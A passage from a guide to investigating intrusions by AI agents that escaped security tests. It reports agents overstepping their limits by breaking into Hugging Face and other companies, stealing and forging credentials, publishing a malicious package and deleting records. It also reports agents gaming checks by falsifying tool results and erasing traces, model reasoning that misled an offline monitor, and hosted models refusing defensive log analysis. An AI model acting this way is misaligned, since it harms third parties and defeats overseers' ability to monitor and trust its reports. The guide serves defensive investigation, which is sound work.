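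Much of what the agents had stored was unreadable at first because they had split it into pieces, compressed it and scrambled it with XOR, an operation that combines data with a key bit by bit. Applying the same key again restores the original. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) reports that the agents had leaked the key in their own logs. Hugging Face used an AI model to work out the scheme and recover the key. A plain text search had found only about a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face could read after decoding the data, so relying on that search would have produced a much shorter list of credentials to revoke.

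Outside researchers had a harder time with the links they found in September. They encountered hundreds of encoding formats, and some chains held encrypted data whose keys were only in other chains. Unreadable files are therefore worth keeping, because the key may turn up later in a record that seems unrelated.

### Why hosted models refused to help

The log contained 17,600 actions, too many for people to read closely during an emergency, so Hugging Face ran its own AI agents over it to rebuild the sequence, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real effects from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

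It first tried leading models that other companies host, but their safeguards blocked the requests. According to noze, the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, and they treated analyzing an attack the same as launching one. Hatagale writes that the models refused much of the work, but not all of it.

Providers can't easily tell defenders from attackers, because a defender who wants to understand a piece of attack code and an attacker who wants to improve it may send exactly the same text. If a model helped everyone who claimed to be investigating a break-in, attackers would make that claim too. Hugging Face said it wasn't arguing against safeguards on hosted models, but the agents that attacked it had been running with reduced safeguards, so the restrictions applied only to the defenders.

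Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run without going through a provider. Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines, using a version that Nvidia had compressed. The logs were full of stolen credentials, so running the model locally also avoided creating another copy of them at a provider.

*Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), published four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, is a guide to running an open model for cyber defense. SANS is skeptical of relying on special permission from a provider: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." This advice is sound because a team under attack has little time to apply for an exception or find out what a new model gets wrong. Smaller organizations may lack the hardware to run a model, but they could ask a forensic company to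 keep one ready for them.

Hosted models can do this sort of work if the provider agrees. In August, Wijk and colleagues analyzed the agents' transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. OpenAI raised their rate limits and gave them free credits, of which they used roughly $400,000 worth in six days. OpenAI had invited these investigators, so other defenders can infer little from this special arrangement about how a provider would treat them. They should test their usual hosted model on logs from an old incident, with the credentials removed, and repeat the test from time to time because providers change their safeguards.

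### Checking a timeline that a model has made

Wijk and colleagues describe the AI agents that did much of their analysis as often unreliable. Their search for falsified tool results missed some cases, including one by the agent that had started the main message board. The results also depended heavily on how a question was worded. When they asked which agents had shown a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, the answer was at least 20%. Earlier estimates came to around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also counted some other ways of cheating the test's scorer.

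A timeline written by a model needs checks that do not depend on the model. Every entry should point to an exact place in an original record, so that ordinary software can verify that the place exists and that the time and account match. Ordinary software should also do the counting.

Some decoded data can be checked just as strictly. According to noze, the agents' messages carried sequence numbers and checksums (short values computed from the content). The checksum will match if a model has decoded the message correctly, and almost certainly won't if the model has filled a gap with plausible text.

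People then need to check a random sample of the entries against the original records. If they check 300 entries and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1% (roughly three divided by the sample size). In a timeline of 17,613 actions, a 1% error rate would still mean about 176 wrong entries, so people should check every entry that would lead to a serious step, such as telling a customer that someone had read their data.

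To find events the model left out, reviewers need to read parts of the raw logs that contributed no entries to the timeline, because a sample of the timeline contains only what the model included. They can also hold back some events that people have already established and see whether the model finds them. If it finds 45 out of 50, it has missed 10% of those events. It has probably missed a higher share of the obscure ones, because the events that people establish first tend to be easy to find.

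The analysis itself also carries a security risk, because the model reads text the intruder wrote, and some of that text could contain instructions that influence it. The model should work on copies, without internet access or permission to change anything else.

### An example from July 11

The break-in to Hugging Face's servers began with a dataset. According to OpenAI's event table, the source for the times below, at 03:12 UTC on July 11 an agent prepared a file that would make a Hugging Face server read its own settings, including secrets, and return them.

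| Time (UTC) | Event | Record that shows it | Record that can confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 04:35 | An agent uploads the file | OpenAI's transcript, with the command and the reply | Hugging Face's history of the dataset, with the account and time |
| 04:38 | A server returns its secrets | The same transcript, with the returned text | Hugging Face's request log, and the secrets that the server really held |
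| 05:04 | The credentials appear on the message board | Artifactory's stored messages | Hugging Face's list of the credentials it had issued |

The event at 04:38 is the hardest to prove. A request log may record that the server responded but not what it sent, so Hugging Face might know that something had left but not what. OpenAI's transcript contains the response. If a long random credential in it matches one that the server held, the leak is practically certain, because a model couldn't have guessed it.

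Only OpenAI could have seen the post at 05:04. The next sign visible to Hugging Face might have been someone using the credential from an unfamiliar address. The upload must have come before the leak, but they are only three minutes apart, so a small clock error could reverse them in the timeline. Wijk and colleagues warn that their reconstructed times for the message board may be slightly off.

A responder would have had three minutes to stop the file from working, which only an automatic check could realistically do. Early on a Saturday morning, few teams could notice the leak, work out which credentials the server had exposed and revoke them in the 26 minutes before other agents could see them.

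Defenders had more time to prevent the next step. The agents first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server at 16:07, about eleven and a half hours after the 04:38 leak. They used a different flaw in the same dataset loader, so revoking the credentials might not have stopped them. Shutting down the loader would have blocked the use of both flaws, and a defender who understood the leak by midday would still have had time to do it.

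### Why an agent's own account is not proof

In a transcript, the model's own statements are much weaker evidence than its tool results. In its November 2025 report on a spying campaign that used Claude Code, Anthropic said Claude had often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. Claude claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. A responder who had only the model's summary of such a run could greatly overestimate the number of victims and the amount of stolen data.

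The agent's record of its activity may also be incomplete. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long run the harness may replace older material with a summary, a process called compaction. If the summary leaves out a login or reports an attempt as a success, the agent may repeat the mistake in every later statement. Operators should save the full record elsewhere before compaction, because omitted details can't be recovered from the summary. A container reset in OpenAI's tests had a similar effect, because it returned the agent's memory to an earlier state.

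Agreement among agents is also weak evidence, because they often get their information from one another. Many of OpenAI's agents believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the task in the intended way. They spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI had never implemented, according to Wijk and colleagues. On another occasion, an agent reported on the message board that a stolen pair of cloud credentials was valid. After a report like that, responders should revoke the credentials at once and then check the cloud provider's logs to see whether anyone had used them.

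Tool results can also be false, since some of OpenAI's agents falsified theirs. In one test that Wijk and colleagues describe, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST" because a hidden process had replaced the command. In the cases they saw, the agents' written reasoning about tampering was always about fooling the scorer rather than people, but the effect on an investigation is the same whatever the motive.

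An agent had to set up the technique first, and those steps remained visible in its transcript. The technique also couldn't remove anything already in the transcript. Investigators can therefore search for the setup and mark every later tool result in that run as unreliable until another record supports it. If the agent says after the setup that it copied a database, and the only support is a tool result from the same run, the timeline entry should stay at "attempted".

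## Finding every run and every affected organization

A timeline of one run shows what one agent did, but the fault that let it out of its test was usually present in other agents' runs too. Anthropic's models broke into real systems during tests from a company called Irregular. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes its usual work as running at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, with the new model, a baseline for comparison and often other models. If a test environment is open to the internet by mistake, it may be open in all of those runs, and which agents notice depends partly on chance.

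Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs. Inside the company's system it found user accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left. Investigators should treat an account like that as a lead, because it may come from a run they haven't found yet or from another operator's agent.

OpenAI also found activity from before July. On May 26, agents in an unrelated research workload found six Hugging Face user tokens exposed on the internet, used them to create a repository, and set up a small web proxy on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has no evidence linking this to the intrusion that Hugging Face disclosed in July. The agents still used other people's accounts without authorization, and a search of only the July ExploitGym runs would have missed it.

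Once investigators have found one run, they can look for others with the same test, target, credentials, model or route to the internet. The route is particularly useful because it can link runs on different challenges. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that broke into third parties' systems in January reached the internet by the same path that the internal research model later found while working on a different challenge.

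### Transcripts that nobody searched

A search can miss an intrusion because it left out the relevant transcript or because the reviewer overlooked the signs in it. Searching more transcripts can fix only the first problem, and reviewing them better can fix only the second.

In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in six runs. It wanted to disclose quickly, so it relied on AI agents for the search, which missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found this set, which included the January intrusion, in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models.

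Part of the problem was probably that the search started from beliefs about which tests had internet access, and mistakes in such beliefs had caused the incidents. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source who said the AI companies and Irregular weren't fully aligned on procedures and safeguards. If the people responsible for a test disagree about its setup, its documentation is a poor guide to which transcripts need searching. Network logs are a better guide because they record the connections that actually occurred.

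About seven months passed between the January intrusion and its discovery. Many organizations delete detailed logs sooner than that, so the affected party may have had little evidence left to check Anthropic's account against.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as transcripts from training environments, subagents (agents that another agent starts), and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. The first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 1.9% of the total, that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found all four incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity, though there may have been milder ones.

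Such a broad search makes it much less likely that a whole set of transcripts was left out again. But the first stage discarded about 98% of the transcripts, so any intrusion it missed never reached the second stage. For example, an agent that reaches outside systems through an internal relay might leave only the relay's name in its transcript, with no public address for a filter to detect.

### Checking the transcripts against another record

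The investigation of OpenAI's agents included a good test of whether a set of transcripts is complete. OpenAI first gave Wijk and colleagues about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of steps in the intrusion. After they noted that this set was incomplete, OpenAI provided an overlapping set of 1,196. This time it used a simpler rule and took every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to July 13 that contained both the location of the main message board and the prefix agents used for their messages. Together the two sets contained about 1,300 distinct transcripts.

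The investigators then picked 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the action that produced each one. From the results, they estimated that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. The transcripts they could read covered a smaller share, a bit over 90%, because most were missing a little of what the agent had done, partly due to container resets.

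This test worked because the message board was stored separately from the transcripts. Operators whose agents had no message board could run the same test on network logs by picking outside connections at random and looking for the command that caused each one. A connection without a matching command could mean a transcript is missing, incomplete or falsified.

In a report published by METR, Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal research model, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. A count based on the first set of transcripts could not have exceeded 285.

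The figure of 700 may be slightly low, because the selection rule could have missed an agent that attacked Hugging Face without touching the main message board. Agents also shared files through outside services and Hugging Face datasets, though this seems to have been a small part of their communication. AI agents also did much of the work of classifying who took part, and they could have wrongly included some agents or missed others.

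### What finding four out of four proves

Even when a search covers the right transcripts, the signs can be hard to spot. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so people reading runs at random would have had to read about 55,000 to have a 95% chance of coming across even one of the six. Irregular reports a similar rate, fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, and adds that the trouble usually started after hundreds of turns. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model attacked its intended target for about 1,800 actions and found the real company only in the last eighth of the run.

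Searching for where commands went is more useful than searching for hostile commands, because a hacking test is full of hostile commands. Anthropic ran the classifiers that block hacking in its public models on three of the incidents, and they flagged more than 40% of the turns in each, including many from before the model had reached the internet.

Anthropic's wider search found all four known incidents, but four cases are too few to establish a high detection rate. Suppose the search has the same chance *d* of finding each incident, independently of the others. The chance of finding all four is then *d*⁴, which is less than 5% if *d* is below 0.05^(1/4), or about 0.47. So at one-sided 95% confidence, four out of four supports a detection rate of only about 47% or more. To support a rate of at least 90%, a search would have to find 29 out of 29, and to support at least 95%, 59 out of 59.

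If the search found all seven runs again, counting runs instead of the four incidents would raise the bound to about 65%. But the four Opus 4.7 runs were so alike that any search that found one would probably find the others, so counting them separately adds little independent evidence.

Even the 47% holds only if the known cases are representative and did not shape the search, and both conditions are doubtful. All four incidents came from hacking tests by the same partner, while the wider search also covered ordinary training and evaluations, where a break-in might look different. Earlier searches had already found these four, so they may be easier to find than most. Anthropic also knew about all four when it designed the wider search. If its staff adjusted the search until it found them, that result would not show how well the search finds other cases.

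The search found no new incidents. If its 47% detection rate is right, this is fairly good evidence against many more incidents like the known ones, but weak evidence against one or two. At that rate, the search would have about a 53% chance of missing a single remaining incident, but only about a 4% chance of missing all of them if there were five.

To test the search, investigators can plant realistic intrusions in copies of ordinary transcripts and count how many it finds. People who didn't design the search should write the intrusions, varying the route to the internet, the kind of task and what the model writes about its own behavior. This is a better test than checking a random sample of the discarded transcripts. If people read 300 and found nothing, up to about 1% of the discards, or over 4 million transcripts, could still contain an intrusion.

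### When the model's reasoning misleads the search

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". According to Anthropic, the model then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, partly because it didn't recognize the authorities behind the security certificates and partly because the date was in 2026. This argument appears in the transcript well before the package goes online, and it may also persuade another AI model that reads the transcript.

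Anthropic tested this with its offline monitor, an AI system that reviews transcripts after the fact. With the reasoning included, the monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, and Anthropic concludes that the monitor would probably have missed the incident. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

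Removing the reasoning from every transcript would make the search miss other cases. The monitor caught the internal research model's intrusion, but probably only because the model's reasoning described the harm it had done. The tool calls and results alone did not set off the monitor. A search should therefore read each transcript both with and without the reasoning and pass on any that are flagged in either reading. Reading each transcript twice roughly doubles the computation, which is considerable with millions of transcripts, but operators could limit the double reading to runs that show signs of internet access.

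The 50% figure doesn't show how accurate the monitor is, because in a hacking test, a monitor that can't see the model's reasoning might flag half the actions of a model that is doing exactly what the test asks. Anthropic would need to run the same monitor on harmless tests to know how informative its flags are. In a run of about 1,900 actions, a 1% flag rate still produces around 19 flags. A rule that sent any run with a single flag to a person would have caught this one, though it might produce more false alarms than people could read.

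Investigators can also show a model each piece of evidence without the rest of the transcript. Separate copies of Mythos 5 judged that 79% of the tool results from this run probably came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly acknowledged signs that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions.

Wijk and colleagues had a similar problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and had given the change a harmless-looking description. The first model's summary did not make clear that the proposal was deceptive. A second model's review suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

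### Following the malicious package

Once investigators have identified a run, they need to find everyone it affected, which may include people the agent never meant to attack. Mythos 5's target was a fictional company. In the test environment, the model found setup instructions for the company's new developers, which included installing a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the company's systems to install it.

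PyPI required an account, which required an email address, and the email providers the model first tried required a phone number. The model tried and failed to buy a phone number, using credentials for online payment processors and searching for cryptocurrency. It eventually found a free, disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. It had reached the real internet by about its 30th action but published the package only after about 1,400 actions.

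The model published three versions of the package. PyPI's automatic defenses removed it in under an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors that install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. On one vendor's scanner, the package was able to reach credentials and sent them to a collection point that the model had set up. The model then used them to enter the vendor's live database. The model had no information about this vendor when it published the package, and it was preparing another package when its session timed out.

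An investigator who asked only whom the model had meant to attack would have ended up with a company that doesn't exist. It is more useful to start from each thing the model used or obtained and ask whose it was:

| Lead | Whom it points to | What to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The package and the PyPI account | PyPI | Which addresses downloaded each version, and when |
| The collection point | Owners of the systems that reported back | Which credentials and files the package could reach |
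| The scanner's credentials | The security vendor | Every system that accepted them |
| The vendor's database | The vendor, and possibly its customers | Whose records it held |
| The payment credentials | Their owners | Whether anyone else could still use them |

Investigators should compare the PyPI download records with the reports received at the collection point, because either can be wrong on its own. A download doesn't prove that anyone ran the package, and a firewall may have blocked a machine that ran it from reporting back.

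This work could go on indefinitely, so investigators need a rule for when to stop. For each organization, they can ask whether the agent obtained anything there that would work elsewhere, such as a password or a key. If it did, they check every place that would accept it. Otherwise, they have no reason to extend the search from that organization.

Investigators also have to decide which organizations count as affected. In July, Anthropic said its models had gained access to the systems of three organizations. That total includes the vendor with the database but not the owners of the other 14 systems that ran the package. These owners may have lost nothing, particularly if their scanners were well isolated. But the agent's code ran on their machines without their permission, so they are affected too and need to know about it so they can check for themselves. The internal research model's scan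 of roughly 9,000 targets is different, because a scan alone doesn't get into a system. Investigators would first look for targets where the model tried to log in or exploit a flaw.

### Accounts and services on the way to Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents used other people's accounts and machines to reach Hugging Face. One of these accounts was the staging account on the storage platform that OpenAI calls Organization 1. OpenAI found no evidence that the agents affected the platform beyond using this account.

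The platform needs enough information to search its logs for other accounts the agents used. The account's owner needs to know what changed, because one agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol added a new tag (a name that points to a particular software image) to an existing repository. Anyone who downloads software from that repository might also need to know, depending on where the tag pointed.

An agent also found 14 user credentials for Hugging Face itself in a public dataset. It confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform, then posted the credentials on the message board. The account owners or someone else had exposed the credentials, but the owners had not given the agents permission to use them. Investigators need to check each account for use by any agent that could read the board.

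The Modal-hosted application that the agents used as their base led to more people to contact. From there, the agents sent requests to other companies' services with credentials that had already leaked, and passed results through public paste sites. The affected party was Modal's customer, but Modal and the paste sites could also hold useful records. Investigators may need to ask a company for records even if no one broke into it.

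The public list of these third parties is probably incomplete. When OpenAI assembled the first set of transcripts for Wijk and colleagues, some of its search terms referred to outside services that nobody had yet publicly connected to the incident. The investigators left those names out of their report. The search terms show that OpenAI had reason to look into these services, but they don't establish that an agent broke into any of them.

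### From one operator to the next

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic to start its review two days later. Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on July 27. Irregular says that after working with one customer, presumably Anthropic, it disabled the affected test and reviewed its logs. According to Sabin, Irregular notified the relevant AI companies in late July.

One of them was Meta. The company said on August 5 that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access and that the model had exploited a vulnerability in an outside service, CTV News reported. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reports that it also changed the company's internal systems. Fortune (2026) credits The Information with the first report, which Meta then confirmed. The public learned of the incident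 that way, but Meta more likely learned of it from Irregular's notice. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reports that Irregular told the BBC this was the same fault in its test environment that others had already disclosed.

Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May, during a test whose fictional company shared its name with a real one. It guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. Google confirmed this on September 18, after a report in The Wall Street Journal, and said it had contacted the affected organizations. If Google first learned of the break-ins from Irregular's notice in late July, they had gone unnoticed for about two months. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a similar case, an Irregular test in which a model attacked a real website because the site's domain matched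 the fictional target's name.

Irregular says that different models, from several of its customers, attacked the same real domain. Each customer could find only its own runs, so any one of them could have told the domain's owner about only part of what had happened. Irregular had worked with all of them and was much better placed to connect the attacks. An operator that discovers an intrusion in a partner's test should therefore tell the partner at once, before finishing its own search. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on a Friday and told Irregular the following Monday.

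Irregular also traces the attacks on that domain to a single test scenario. Searching only that scenario would have found the Opus 4.7 runs but missed the malicious package, the internal research model's intrusion and the January intrusion, which all came from other scenarios in Irregular's tests.

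## Establishing what was touched

Once investigators know which organizations an agent affected, they have to find out how far it got in each one. Anthropic's internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets, while OpenAI's agents took over servers at Hugging Face. A scanned company may not need to do anything, but Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure.

### A scale of contact

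The scale below distinguishes eight kinds of contact. Responders should apply it to each system separately, because an agent may control one server but have only scanned another.

| Contact | What the agent did | Record that proves it | Record that can rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned | Checked whether the system responds | Network log of the probes, or the scan command and its targets in a transcript | Complete network log from the agent's side, with no traffic to the system |
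| Reached | Got a reply from the system's software | The reply in a transcript, or the system's request log | Firewall log showing that it blocked every attempt |
| Logged in | Used a credential that the system accepted | Login log that matches the agent's transcript or address | Complete login log with a legitimate user behind every session |
| Read | Received data from the system | Log of opened files or answered queries, or the data itself in a transcript | Complete log of reads, or proof that the system refused every request |
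| Changed | Created, altered or deleted something | Audit log, or a difference from a trusted copy | Match with a trusted copy, plus a complete log of changes in case the agent reversed one |
| Ran code | Made the system execute its commands | Log of started programs, or output that only that machine could have produced | Complete log of started programs, kept on another machine |
| Gained administrator control | Obtained full rights over a machine or cluster | A successful action that only an administrator can take | The limits of every credential it held, plus evidence that it found no way around them |
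| Left a way back in | Left an account, key or program that works after the run ends | The account, key or program itself | Usually none, so responders rebuild the system and replace its credentials |

An agent doesn't have to reach the levels in order. It can run code on a server without logging in, which is how OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face. Marking each level as proved, ruled out or still open is therefore better than giving each system a single grade.

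An empty log rules out an action only if the system would have logged it, the log covers the whole period, and the agent could not have edited the log. The last condition matters here because Swarm traces found that the agents had tried to remove traces of their work.

Two levels of access can be close together. The leak of secrets from a Hugging Face server on the morning of July 11 was only a read, because the agent had not run a command there. Later that day, according to OpenAI, an agent confirmed that another flaw would let it run commands, but didn't run one. An agent first did so at 16:07 UTC. That evening, a separate run downloaded four files of results that the compromised servers had already uploaded to a public dataset. That run held stolen data but had not contacted the servers, so it belongs in the account of who held the data, not in the list of machines that agents entered.

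The number of actions an agent took is a poor guide to how far it got. According to Fortune, most of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered were failures, but the successful ones were enough for the agents to move from one system to the next.

### Following the credentials

A key that an agent reads on one machine may open several others. Those systems may show no sign of a break-in, because the agent simply logs in. Each exposed credential therefore calls for a further search of everything it could open, from the moment the agent could have read it until it stopped working. Responders can do this in five steps:

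1. List every credential stored anywhere the agent could read, including those it doesn't seem to have used.
2. For each one, note the earliest time the agent could have read it and the time it stopped working. A session opened with a credential can outlast it, so the end of the window may be later than the revocation.
3. List every system that would have accepted the credential in that window, using the permissions in force at the time.
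4. Search those systems' logs for uses that no legitimate person or program can account for.
5. If one of those uses could have exposed another credential, start again with that one.

Without the fourth step, the result is a list of everything the agent could have reached, which is what responders need when deciding what to revoke. The fourth step narrows the list to what the agent probably did reach.

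Suppose an agent reads a build server's settings at 09:00 and finds key A, which opens a file store and a customer database. The company revokes key A at 15:00. A file in the store contains key B, which opens the payroll system. The company discovers this and revokes key B at 18:00.

| Search | Window | What the logs show | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key A in the file store | 09:00–15:00 | 42 reads, 40 of which match scheduled jobs; the other two, at 11:10 and 11:12, do not | The agent probably read two files; the one at 11:10 contained key B |
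| Key A in the database | 09:00–15:00 | A complete login log with no use of key A | Login with key A ruled out |
| Key B in payroll | 11:10–18:00 | One unexplained login at 16:30, and no log of reads | The agent probably logged in; whether it read anything is still open |

If the responders had stopped at 15:00, when key A stopped working, they would have missed the payroll login. They also had to match the 40 ordinary reads to scheduled jobs instead of network addresses, because an agent working from the build server would have shared the jobs' address. If the file store had kept no log of reads, they would have had to start the window for key B at 09:00.

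The real chain at Hugging Face was longer and took less than three hours. At 19:59 on July 11, according to Intelliway, the agents entered an internal database with a fixed credential from a server they had compromised. At 20:23 they read the file with 136 production keys, each of which needed its own search. At 21:23 they used a stolen VPN key to join the company's private network. At 22:43 they reached a connector, a service that links internal systems, whose shared credential gave them administrator rights. noze reports that a setup error had put the credential's account in an unrestricted administrators' group. A responder who looked up what the credential was supposed to do would have set far too small a scope, so the third step has to use the permissions the system actually enforced.

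The agents also took a key that Hugging Face used to sign access tokens, then used it to make valid tokens. A system that accepts such a token may log an ordinary login. Investigators can find the forgeries by looking for tokens that systems accepted but the company never issued. This works only if the company keeps records of both accepted and issued tokens, and short-lived tokens are easy to leave out.

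Refused requests can help narrow the search. One agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol obtained temporary credentials for a Hugging Face machine that let it read information about the machine and its workload, but the system denied its attempts to list more of the cluster or read the cluster's secrets. These refusals are good evidence of what that agent could not do with those credentials, but they don't rule out access by other agents, several of which had better credentials.

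### How far the agents got at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. As soon as the script they installed started, it uploaded a file identifying the worker, and OpenAI's count grew as more of these files came in. A file with details available only on one worker is strong evidence that the code ran there. The count may still be a little low, because it would miss any worker that ran the script but failed to upload its file, unless another record showed that the script ran there.

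According to OpenAI, the agents also gained root access, or full control of the operating system, on at least one node, a machine that runs many such workloads. Intelliway and noze, which both summarize Hugging Face's timeline, report eleven such nodes. The figures are compatible because OpenAI's is a minimum. Hugging Face could examine the machines directly, so its figure is the safer one to use when deciding what to rebuild.

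The accounts of administrator access are harder to reconcile. OpenAI's summary reports administrator-equivalent access to one cluster, but its detailed account calls this read-only inventory access and says the agent listed about 54 destinations that the connector offered. noze describes full administrator rights across several internal clusters. noze may be describing what the credential allowed, and OpenAI what the agent did with it. On the scale, the credential made administrator control available, but listing the destinations doesn't show that the agent entered any of them.

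Early on July 12, an agent created a privileged pod in a separate connected cluster. The pod was running with access to its host machine's disk, network and processes, which is much stronger evidence of control than a list of clusters. Shortly afterwards, another run created a pod in a second connected cluster. Responders should check whether such pods started, because creating a pod changes the cluster even if no code ever runs in it.

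On July 13 the agents opened a draft pull request, a proposed change marked as unfinished, in a private source code repository. This triggered the repository's automatic tests, which ran the agents' code, and that code sent a signal over the network. OpenAI reports that the pull request was closed and its branch deleted, and that the change was never merged into Hugging Face's software, released or deployed to production. The agents' code still ran on the testing system, so responders need to include that system and any credentials it held in their search.

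This episode also shows why responders should check a repository's history as well as its current contents. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorized commits (saved changes), branches or changes to the automatic workflows. This finding seems to conflict with OpenAI's account, because a pull request normally needs a branch with at least one commit. The review may have covered only what remained after the branch was deleted, or only changes that could have reached users. The code-hosting service's audit log should record the branch's creation and deletion, and would probably resolve the conflict.

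In the other systems they reached, the agents only read data, as far as the evidence shows. noze reports that the agents read an internal database but never wrote to it. Swarm traces found that they searched Hugging Face's Slack, its internal messaging service, for information about their test. Colleagues sometimes send each other passwords in messages, so investigators should also look for credentials in the messages the agents could see.

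According to Hugging Face's own timeline, quoted by Schneier, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to the security tests. The agents also read some operational records of searches on the dataset server. This is a small amount of customer data for such deep access, which fits with agents that were looking for test solutions. But Hugging Face's access records are much better evidence of what the agents left alone than the agents' aim is, because they also took many credentials that had nothing to do with the solutions.

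### The company that Opus 4.7 attacked

In the Claude Opus 4.7 incident, Irregular had given the test's fictional target company a name that matched the domain of a real website. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching its simulated target, then found the real company on the internet and looked for and exploited weaknesses there. Anthropic reported in July that the model extracted credentials for the company's applications and infrastructure and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic considered this the most serious impact of the three incidents it had found by then.

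In two of the runs, the model recognized that the system was real and then reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. In a later assessment, Anthropic found that the model had almost never questioned whether it was allowed to attack a company it could reach and that had the right name. When Anthropic replayed parts of the transcript with clues that the attack was unauthorized, the model went ahead much less often.

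The later assessment also reports that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic's July report had not mentioned any deletion. On the scale, the deletion means the model changed the company's systems as well as reading from them. The company has to replace credentials and find out whose data the model saw, as it would if the model had only read data. It also has to restore the missing records, preferably by comparing the database with a backup from before the first run.

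Deletion can remove evidence. If an agent deletes a user account, the account's name and creation date may disappear with it, leaving log entries that refer only to an account number. A backup made while the account existed can supply the missing details. Otherwise, the agent's transcript may be the only remaining record of what the account was.

Investigators also had to work out which agent had done what. For example, the model found the account "ctf@example.com" inside the company's system, but an earlier Opus 4.7 run, another developer's model or a person could have created it.

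The best way to find out whether one of the runs created the account is to compare the account's creation time with the actions in every known transcript. A transcript that shows a run creating the account at that time settles the question. If the account is older than all the known runs, they cannot have created it, and the company should look for another intruder. Deletions need the same comparison, because if one run deleted an account that another run created, the company has lost some evidence but no customer accounts.

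Damage from several runs can't simply be added up. If four runs each read the same 300 rows, they accessed the table four times but exposed only 300 records. The company needs the number of distinct records to know whom to warn. It needs the time of each access to know how long credentials were exposed, because a key's exposure starts when the first run reads it. Anthropic's first three incidents date back as far as April, and it notified the organizations on July 27. A key that an agent took in April could have remained usable for over three months if the company had no reason to replace it.

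### Checking that nothing was altered

Investigators check whether a file has been altered by computing its digest, a short value that changes if the file changes, and comparing it with the digest of a trusted copy. noze reports that Hugging Face did this for its published packages and container images (the packaged software from which containers start), and that they matched the expected digests.

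A match is strong evidence that nobody has altered the file since someone recorded the expected digest, as long as that digest comes from somewhere the agents could not change. It doesn't show that the file was safe to begin with. If an agent had added malicious code to the source before the company built a package, the package would still match its recorded digest, so Hugging Face's review of its source code and automatic workflows matters as well.

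In its July 16 notice, Hugging Face called only its container images and packages "verified clean". For public models, datasets and Spaces (applications that users host on the platform), it reported no evidence of tampering. In its July 27 timeline, it went further, saying that no customer-facing models, datasets or Spaces were affected apart from the five datasets. That may well be right, but a search that found no tampering is weaker evidence than a matching digest.

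Public models are harder to verify than packages because Hugging Face doesn't publish most of them. Their owners can change them at any time, so Hugging Face may not have a single expected digest to compare them with. A change made with one of the 14 user credentials that the agents held would look as if the owner had made it. Owners can best detect such a change by comparing the hosted files with their own copies. Hugging Face advised all its users to review recent activity on their accounts.

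Sometimes investigators know that an agent replaced a file and have to find out whether anyone used the replacement. OpenAI had to do this for an image its agents replaced in Artifactory, which kept local copies of images from outside sources. On July 9, an agent sent Artifactory a request that the software parsed one way when choosing what to download and another way when choosing where to store it. Artifactory fetched the agents' image from the staging account and stored it under the name of a trusted CyberGym image. If a test machine had started or restarted with that image, it could have run the agents' code automatically.

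OpenAI found no evidence that any workload had used the poisoned image. To rule out that any had, investigators would need to know what every relevant machine downloaded between the substitution and the cleanup. They would need records of the image digests, because the real and poisoned images had the same name. They would also need to check copies on the test machines, because a machine that had already downloaded the poisoned image might keep using it after its removal from Artifactory.

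Artifactory's logs are weaker evidence than usual because the agents gained the ability to run commands on its server on July 13, which may have allowed them to alter the logs. Logs from the machines that start containers would be better evidence, provided the agents didn't control those machines too.

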